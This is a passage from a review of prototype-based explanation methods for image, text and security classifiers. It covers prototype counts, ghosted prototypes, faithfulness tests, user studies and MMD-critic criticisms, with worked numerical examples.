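KMEx leaves the encoder unchanged. On seven image datasets, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's, with five prototypes per class, or 20 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled male or female. As with the tree ensembles, similar accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the network was right 85.6 per cent of the time and KMEx 85.3 per cent, so they could agree on as few as 71 per cent of the images. Gautam and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a new model that reuses the old encoder.

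Varying the number of prototypes per class hardly changed accuracy. If the encoder keeps the classes far apart, a single prototype can identify a class however varied its members are. The heat maps showing which pixels mattered also stayed about as robust and as similar to the original network's. The one exception was STL-10, a smaller set of photographs, where using more prototypes left some of them unused.

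The examples did become more informative as prototypes were added. CelebA labels each face for 40 attributes, such as glasses, and the examples captured more of these attributes before the gain levelled off. The correlations between attributes also came closer to those in the full dataset. Any longer list of faces would produce some of this improvement. An attribute that 5 per cent of faces have will appear at least once among four random faces 19 per cent of the time, and among 40 random faces 87 per cent of the time. A comparison with random faces would show how much k-means contributes.

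### Unused prototypes

The pull term counts only the prototype nearest to each image. If a class has images at 1, 2 and 3 and prototypes at 2 and 40, the prototype at 40 has no effect on the term, so the term does not pull it towards the data. Gautam and colleagues call a prototype "ghosted" if it is not the closest prototype to any training image. They measured how common ghosted prototypes are in several networks, including ProtoVAE, which can also generate images of its prototypes.

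| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| STL-10 photographs | 22% | 64% | 0% |
| QuickDraw sketches | 16% | 56% | 0% |
| CelebA faces | 70% | 34% | 0% |

ProtoPNet had 50 prototypes for the MNIST digits, but about 30 of them had empty cells. A reader would therefore have had 50 pictures to look at, although the explanation divided the data into only about 20 groups. On the faces, ProtoPNet's examples never captured more than 32 of the 40 attributes, even when it had more than 12 prototypes. KMEx's score of zero for empty cells is almost automatic, because each k-means centre is the average of a group of images and so rarely has no image closest to it.

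ProtoPNet can use ghosted prototypes for prediction because its final layer adds up the scores of all the prototypes. Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that networks never use them is therefore too strong for ProtoPNet. For example, an image at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from two prototypes of its class receives scores of 2.4 and 1.8. With equal weights, the second prototype supplies 43 per cent of their combined support, even if it is never the closest prototype to any image. Deleting the ghosted prototypes could thus change some predictions.

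### Removing concepts to test faithfulness

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether prototypes reflect what a network relies on. Their method, PCX, explains ordinary trained networks using prototypes that summarise the reasons for predictions. PCX treats each neuron in a layer as a concept, such as "water" or "red", and calculates how much each one contributed to a prediction. It then groups the predictions for a class by these contributions. The average of each group is a prototype, and one flamingo prototype represents birds standing in water. The grouping method, a Gaussian mixture, resembles k-means but also accounts for the shape and spread of each group.

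To test whether a prototype is faithful to the network's reasoning, Dreyer and colleagues remove the concepts that it marks as important:

1. Find the prototype nearest to the image's own pattern of concepts.
2. Rank the concepts by their importance in that prototype.
3. Set the corresponding neurons to zero, one after another, and record how far the network's score for the class falls.

If the prototype correctly identifies what the network relies on, the score falls early. The result is an average over all the steps.

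Suppose four concepts contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the score for a flamingo, and removing a concept lowers the score by exactly its contribution.

| | Red | Feathers | Water | Beak | Distance from image | Total fall after each removal | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 40, 70, 90, 100 | 75 |
| Prototype A | 70 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 40, 70, 90, 100 | 75 |
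| Prototype B | 30 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 16 | 30, 70, 80, 100 | 70 |

Prototype B is less than half as far from the image as prototype A, so it represents the image better. But A does better in the removal test because it ranks the concepts in the right order. Average distance measures how close the numbers are, while the removal test depends on their order and on how the network responds. A real network responds in more complicated ways than the one in this example, and zeroing many neurons can put it in a state that never occurs in normal use.

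Dreyer and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class for 20 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Measure | What it tests | Effect of more prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Matching new predictions to the right class among eight related species | Rose |
| Outlier detection | Recognising that an image shows a species outside those eight | Rose |
| Sparseness | Whether a few concepts account for most of the importance | Rose |
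| Stability | Whether different subsets of the data give similar prototypes | Fell |
| Faithfulness, all concepts removed | How early the score falls | No significant change |
| Faithfulness, top 10% removed | The same, for the most important concepts only | Rose |

"Coverage" here means correct matching, whereas elsewhere it means the share of points within a radius. The fall in stability is unsurprising because each group contains fewer predictions.

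The two faithfulness results are compatible. With more prototypes, the nearest one is more likely to share the image's most important concepts, which helps with the first removals. For later removals, Dreyer and colleagues found that a few broad prototypes seemed to work better. This may be because the order of minor concepts in a small group is mostly noise. The result for the top 10 per cent matters more to readers, who will look at only the leading concepts. Even so, 10 per cent of a layer with 512 neurons is 51 concepts, far more than most people would examine.

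Using more prototypes can also reveal a strategy that a broad average hides. Some of the training photographs for the class "carton" show cats sitting in boxes, and the network had learned to use cat features as evidence of a carton. Dreyer and colleagues had to increase the number of prototypes before these photographs got their own.

### When three prototypes are too few

The number of prototypes had a much greater effect on accuracy in XSEC, a prototype network for computer security. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues designed XSEC for tables of features, such as the number of links in a PDF file (*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, 2026). Each prototype has a mask that selects a few of the features, and the network compares only those, using ProtoPNet's similarity formula. The table shows accuracy for different numbers of prototypes per class.

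| Task | One class for every case | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs | 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Phishing websites | 50% | 50% | 57% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Network intrusions | 50% | 63% | 86% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Families of malicious programs | 23% | 23% | 23% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Types of network attack | 25% | 25% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

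With three prototypes per class, XSEC labelled every PDF as malicious and no website as phishing. Shreekumar and colleagues conclude that three are too few to capture the patterns in the data.

The training settings may also be responsible. XSEC's training penalizes masks that select the same features, and the penalty is summed over all pairs of prototypes. With two classes, ten prototypes per class make 190 pairs, but three per class make only 15. Shreekumar and colleagues kept the other settings fixed, so the penalty was much weaker with three. When they removed the penalty in a separate experiment, the network again assigned every case to one class. Retuning the penalty for three prototypes per class would show whether the small number of prototypes is itself the problem.

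XSEC's prototypes are lists of numbers that an analyst can't interpret, so XSEC instead shows a ranking of features derived from the three best-matching prototypes of the predicted class. Shreekumar and colleagues tested these rankings by randomising the top features, randomising all the others, and copying the top features into a case from another class. For phishing websites and malicious programs, the rankings reflected the predictions best at ten prototypes per class and less well above that. On the two network datasets, the rankings became much worse as prototypes were added, although accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent or higher.

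Shreekumar and colleagues attribute this to noise and to the small number of features in the network data. The fixed choice of three prototypes may also contribute. If all of a class's prototypes had equal scores and weights, three would provide 30 per cent of the support the class gets from its own prototypes when there are ten, but only 10 per cent when there are 30.

### Concise explanations and accuracy

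*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that can use any training image as a prototype instead of relying on a fixed list. The classifier provisionally classifies a new image from the most similar training image, then selects the M network features most informative about that class. For each feature, the K training images with the closest values vote for their own classes, and the majority determines the final classification. The explanation consists of matching regions in the new image and the training images. With five features and three images for each, a reader has 15 pairs to compare.

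After varying M and K, Sivaprasad and colleagues report a tradeoff between accuracy and concise explanations. Their other results suggest roughly how much accuracy is lost by tracing a decision to a few features. COMiX was less accurate than the network it builds on for four of six datasets, by up to about 5 percentage points, and slightly more accurate on the other two. On photographs of 200 bird species, the network scored 79.2 per cent and COMiX 74.1 per cent. A vote among the three nearest images, using all the features at once, scored 79.0 per cent. That vote also produces only three examples, but it doesn't show which features made them similar to the image being classified.

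One of their explanations, for a photograph of a Bombay cat, shows seven training images of Bombay cats and one of a boxer dog. The reader can see that the vote was not unanimous, and can also see which regions the network matched with the dog. The matches do not show the provisional guess, although it determines which features count in the vote.

### Explanations that misreport the reasoning

Prototype-based language models compare texts instead of images. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined three of them, proto-lm, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient, and found that the models' explanations can fail at two points.

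The first failure is in choosing which prototypes to show. In proto-lm and ProtoTEx, a prototype's contribution to a class is its similarity to the text multiplied by a weight in the final layer, but the explanation ranks prototypes by similarity alone. For example, a film review might have a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype with a weight of 0.2, and a similarity of 0.5 to another with a weight of 2. The first contributes 0.18 and the second contributes 1, but the explanation ranks the first higher. Some weights are also negative, so a model may choose a class mainly because the text is unlike the examples of other classes, which a list of similar texts can't show.

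The second failure is that the text shown to represent a prototype may not match it. A learned prototype is a list of numbers that need not match the encoding of any text. The explanation shows the training text with the closest encoding, but the model does not use this text in its calculation. Koulogeorge and colleagues found that every prototype in proto-lm and ProtoTEx differed from the encoding of its text on both datasets they checked.

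Both failures come from the design, so they can occur with any number of prototypes. The models in the study had between 2 and 1,100. A longer list may contain a prototype closer to the new text, but ranking by closeness still leaves out the weights, and the prototypes may still not match real texts. Koulogeorge and colleagues did not measure whether adding prototypes shrinks the gap.

Their repair, Faithful Alignment, has a part for each failure:

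- Faithful retrieval ranks prototypes by weight times similarity and removes negative weights from the final layer.
- Faithful projection replaces each prototype with the closest encoded training text, as ProtoPNet does with image patches.

The repair raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point for proto-lm and ProtoPatient, but lowered it by about 3 points for ProtoTEx. The largest loss was 14.5 points, when a version of ProtoTEx judged whether one sentence follows from another. ProtoTEx does not assign its prototypes to classes, and Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that projection therefore moves some of them to texts from the wrong class.

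The number of prototypes affects how well the repair works. When there were many prototypes but few texts to project them onto, accuracy usually fell sharply. With 200 prototypes and 50 available texts, for example, at least 150 prototypes must duplicate others. Even a successful repair makes only the final steps faithful, because the encoder that turns text into numbers remains unexplained.

KMEx avoids the first failure because the nearest centre alone decides the class. But both KMEx and PCX calculate with averages and illustrate them with the nearest training image, so the second gap remains. How much it matters depends on the distance between the average and the image, so Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to judge faithfulness by degree suits this case better than a pass-or-fail test.

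Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, deliberately leave out projection. Their PRISM models, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their view, a prototype should stand for a range of possible next tokens, whereas each training context has only one. Training keeps the prototypes close to real contexts. The average similarity between a prototype and its nearest context is 0.94 to 1.00, where 1 is the maximum.

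PRISM calculates exactly how much each active prototype adds to a token's score. The score also includes a remainder that the prototypes do not account for. If the prototypes contribute 3 to a score of 10, even a perfect description of them explains only 30% of the score.

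## How many prototypes people can use

The number of prototypes measures interpretability only if people find a shorter list easier to use. Karolczak and Stefanowski support this assumption with an estimate from psychology that working memory holds seven items, give or take two. But they add that a single example can exceed this limit, such as a table row with 500 columns, which people have to read one value at a time.

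### What to count

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) distinguishes the total number of prototypes in a model from the number shown for one prediction. ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by adding up its similarities to prototypes, typically has 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species but shows only ten to explain a prediction.

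Those ten prototypes may be enough for someone questioning one prediction, but checking the whole model requires the rest too. For a user study in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), researchers trained a ProtoPNet on photographs with misleading patches added. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly focused on these patches, and the researchers expected participants to remove them. Ten prototypes picked at random would include at least one of the 27 only about 17 per cent of the time.

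Neither number measures how hard each prototype is to understand. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a classifier that detects whether a picture contains "a sun or a dog". It could use a single prototype for both, but two would be easier to understand. A high total can also exaggerate how much there is to learn. Nauta and Seifert cite a finding that more than 200 of ProtoPNet's prototypes were identical or looked alike.

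### HIVE: ten prototypes or two

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) were the first to test ProtoPNet and a related network, ProtoTree, with people, in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and ran 19 studies with 50 people each. For comparison, they also tested two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map of the important parts of the image.

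ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the image contains a particular one. The tree for birds had 511 prototypes and up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants in the main study saw the earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't use their knowledge of birds. The table shows the results for bird photographs. For the distinction task, it includes only images that the model had classified correctly.

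| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct prediction from four | Average time per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 6.9 minutes |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 6.6 minutes |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | 13.6 minutes |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | 10.4 minutes |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The prototype studies also took longer than the heat-map studies, and ProtoPNet's took about twice as long.

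Judging only two prototypes did not make ProtoTree easier to use. If the two decisions were independent and equally hard, a success rate of 33.8 per cent means that people got each one right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree format was not the obstacle. The prototypes may have been harder to recognise because ProtoTree shares them between species. In a smaller study that Nauta and Seifert describe, people who saw a set of prototypes guessed its class correctly 98 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 per cent for ProtoTree. The networks in these comparisons differ in type as well as in number of prototypes, but the results show that a shorter explanation can be harder to use.

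HIVE participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were not statistically significant, but the reported p-values are consistent with correlations calculated from only ten data points, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

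### Seven methods compared in 2023

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises HIVE for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset and for relying on fine-grained ratings, which different people interpret differently. The paper also objects that HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, although ProtoPNet compares an image with all its prototypes and uses the scores to classify it. HIVE also marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the picture that the network did not respond to. The objection to ratings applies to the confidence and similarity questions, but not to the distinction task, in which people chose one of four predictions.

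Their own study covered six prototype networks and ACE, which finds recurring image patches without classifying anything. They trained all seven on photographs of 200 bird species, 196 car models and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. Workers on Mechanical Turk had to pass a qualification test for each type of task, and the researchers mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless responses. The researchers report how many judgements they collected but not how many people made them.

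There were three tasks:

- **Clarity of a prototype.** People saw prototypes from two methods and chose the one that better marked an identifying part of the subject. In a second version they could also answer "both" or "none".
- **Similarity of a match.** People saw two prototypes, each next to the image region it had matched, and chose the pair that was more alike. This task also had a version with "both" and "none".
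- **Predicting the model.** People saw the ten prototypes that an image had activated most, with numbers in place of class names and with relative similarity scores, and guessed which class the model had chosen.

The table uses the versions with "both" and "none", which show how many prototypes and matches people found acceptable. They cover 1,304 pairs for clarity and 1,984 for similarity. The last column is based on 607 explanations.

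| Method | Clear prototypes | Similar matches | Model's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | – |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

People accepted 95 per cent of TesNet's prototypes as clear but only 43 per cent of its matches as convincing. The way the matches were displayed may partly explain the gap. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that ProtoPNet and its successors highlight a small patch even though, in most versions, the calculation behind it can draw on the whole image.

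Participants could also have scored highly at predicting the model without looking at the pictures. The instructions said that the model chooses a class according to how similar and how frequent its prototypes are, so a participant could pick the class number that appeared most often near the top of the list. This would explain how people correctly guessed 96 per cent of ProtoPNet's choices while finding only 40 per cent of its matches similar.

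A model with few prototypes in total can still need many for each decision. ProtoPool had 202 prototypes for the birds, about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet, because its classes share them. But when Davoodi and colleagues kept only the ten most active prototypes for each image, 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same, and with 100, only 39 per cent did. Most of ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same with ten. The 49 per cent in the table comes only from images for which ten prototypes were enough, so it overstates how well people could follow ProtoPool in general.

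While preparing the study, Davoodi and colleagues noticed that some networks were more than 80 per cent accurate with one prototype per class. TesNet reached about 88 per cent on the seven animal groups with seven prototypes, but the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. To classify a fox correctly, a network only has to place it closer to the fox prototype than to any other, even if the two look little alike. The researchers give no similarity figure for this case and did not test it systematically. Similarity was also poor with more prototypes, so adding them may not be enough to correct it.

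### Studies that vary the number of examples

There appears to be no user study from 2025 or 2026 that changes only the number of prototypes people see. Recent studies mostly ask whether individual prototypes make sense or whether having them is better than having no explanation:

- *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people whether a prototype showed one consistent concept and where it appeared in a new image.
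- *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared prototypes with no explanation, using two groups of 25 people. Prototypes helped people anticipate when a simulated racing car's controller would fail, but did not make them more confident overall.
- *EPIC* (2025) found that people who saw prototypes trusted correct predictions but had trouble spotting wrong ones, as in HIVE.
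- *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) did vary the number, but from the teacher's side. It asked 24 people to choose one, two or three examples with which to teach someone a category, and not how much a learner would gain from each.

There is even less evidence in medicine. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only two studies that tested prototype explanations with people. One had two participants and the other ten clinicians.

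Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly activate one part of a network and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. In an experiment with 23 people, participants tended to do better with nine images than with one, especially when the images were real photographs. With a single photograph, they were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, all nine images illustrated the same pattern, so this is evidence for showing several examples of each prototype rather than for using more prototypes.

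*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations using labelled concepts became much less useful in practice when they included more than 32 concepts. The limit for prototypes could be lower, because the reader first has to work out what each one represents.

Which examples people see can matter as much as how many they see. According to *PCNN* (2023), people who saw only examples from the predicted class accepted up to 81.5 per cent of wrong predictions about birds. Adding examples from other likely classes improved their judgement.

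### MMD-critic

A few examples of what the prototypes miss may help more than the same number of extra prototypes. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, which selects both prototypes and these missed examples, called criticisms. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of points differ. The method chooses prototypes whose distribution matches that of the data, as Jitkrittum (2017) explains in slides of the same title.

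It needs a similarity function, which is usually 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. It then looks for the prototypes with the highest

score = 2 × average similarity between data points and prototypes − average similarity among the prototypes.

The first term raises the score when prototypes resemble many data points, and the second lowers it when prototypes resemble one another. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity among the data points minus this score, so a higher score means the prototypes match the data more closely.

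MMD-critic adds prototypes greedily. The usual guarantee for greedy selection, at least 63 per cent of the best score, applies under certain conditions, but those Jitkrittum lists are strict. With nine points, for example, the similarity between any two must be less than 1/870 of a point's similarity to itself. The guarantee therefore covers only data in which hardly any points are alike, although the algorithm may still work well on other data.

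Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 31, 32 and 33, and similarity falls steadily from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 5. MMD-critic's best two prototypes are then the middles of any two groups, such as 2 and 12, which represent those groups well but leave the third unrepresented. K-medoids would instead choose 32 and a compromise between the two lower groups.

To find what is missing, the method calculates for each point

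witness = average similarity to the data − average similarity to the prototypes.

MMD-critic chooses criticisms whose witness value is far from zero, with an extra term that favours variety. With prototypes at 2 and 12, 32 has the highest witness value, 0.29, and becomes the first criticism. A third of the data lies around 32, so a reader would be wrong to take it for a rare exception.

Criticisms can also mark regions that the prototypes overrepresent, because the method ignores the sign of the witness value. If we add an isolated 50 to the data and keep the same two prototypes, 50 has a witness value of only 0.10, while 1, 3, 11 and 13 each have −0.16, so one of those four becomes the second criticism, ahead of 50. If we add 32 as a third prototype, 50 becomes the first criticism. A criticism can represent a missing group, an overrepresented one or a true exception, and the reader needs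 a label to know which.

### The pilot study of criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested the method with four people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. The groups appeared in one of four ways, three of which used the same number of images, so any criticisms shown replaced prototypes. The last column of the table divides accuracy by time.

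| Images shown | Accuracy | Minutes per question | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 | 0.30 |

Participants were more accurate with criticisms, but they took about a third longer per question even though they didn't see more images. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes.

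The evidence is very weak. Four people each answered 18 questions that counted, which gives about 18 answers for each row of the table if the questions were divided equally. The advantage of adding criticisms is then about two answers. The experiment also had no condition that combined prototypes with randomly chosen extra images, so the benefit may not depend on how the method picks criticisms.

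The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of the number of examples, because neither involves careful selection. Participants took 42 per cent longer when shown every image instead of a small random sample, and their accuracy hardly changed. With only four participants, this is only a hint that a long list can waste a reader's time.

### Weights and spread

Information about each prototype's neighbourhood can also reveal when prototypes represent the data poorly. One option is to give each prototype a weight, such as the share of the data it stands for. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) groups MMD-critic with Protodash, which assigns importance weights to its prototypes.

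Weighting prototypes can reduce the number needed. Suppose 90 per cent of a bank's applicants are alike and the other 10 per cent form a very different group. Without weights, matching these proportions takes ten prototypes, nine of them nearly identical. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, two prototypes are enough. But a weight does not show how varied a group is.

Showing how widely the examples spread around each prototype fills this gap. Nauta and Seifert describe PIP-Net, which illustrates each prototype with several image patches because one patch can be hard to interpret. For tabular data, the spread could be given as a range or as the average distance to the prototype. The next table shows what someone who sees only the prototypes 3 and 32 for the nine numbers would learn from each addition.

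| Addition | What the reader sees | What it reveals | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 67% and 33% | 3 stands for twice as many values | 3 is far from half of them |
| Average distances | 5 and 0.67 | 3 represents its group much less well | Where the poorly represented values are |
| Ranges | 1 to 13 and 31 to 33 | The first group extends well above 3 | The gap between 3 and 11 |
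| One criticism | 12 | Some values are unlike either prototype | How many there are |

When each example has many features, some additions to a set of prototypes require more reading than others. With 20 features, a criticism adds 20 values to read, while a share or an average distance adds one number per prototype. Ranges for every feature add 40 numbers per prototype, which could take longer to read than another example. Average distances are hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know what counts as large.

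Readers also learn less about other cases from criticisms than from prototypes. In *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024), criticisms were generally more varied than prototypes and lay farther from the rest of the data. A list with many criticisms could give readers a poor idea of what is typical. A sensible design might show shares and average distances for every prototype, and add criticisms or several members of the group only where the fit is poor. To test this design, researchers would need to give people the same prototypes with and without each addition, and measure their accuracy and reading time.
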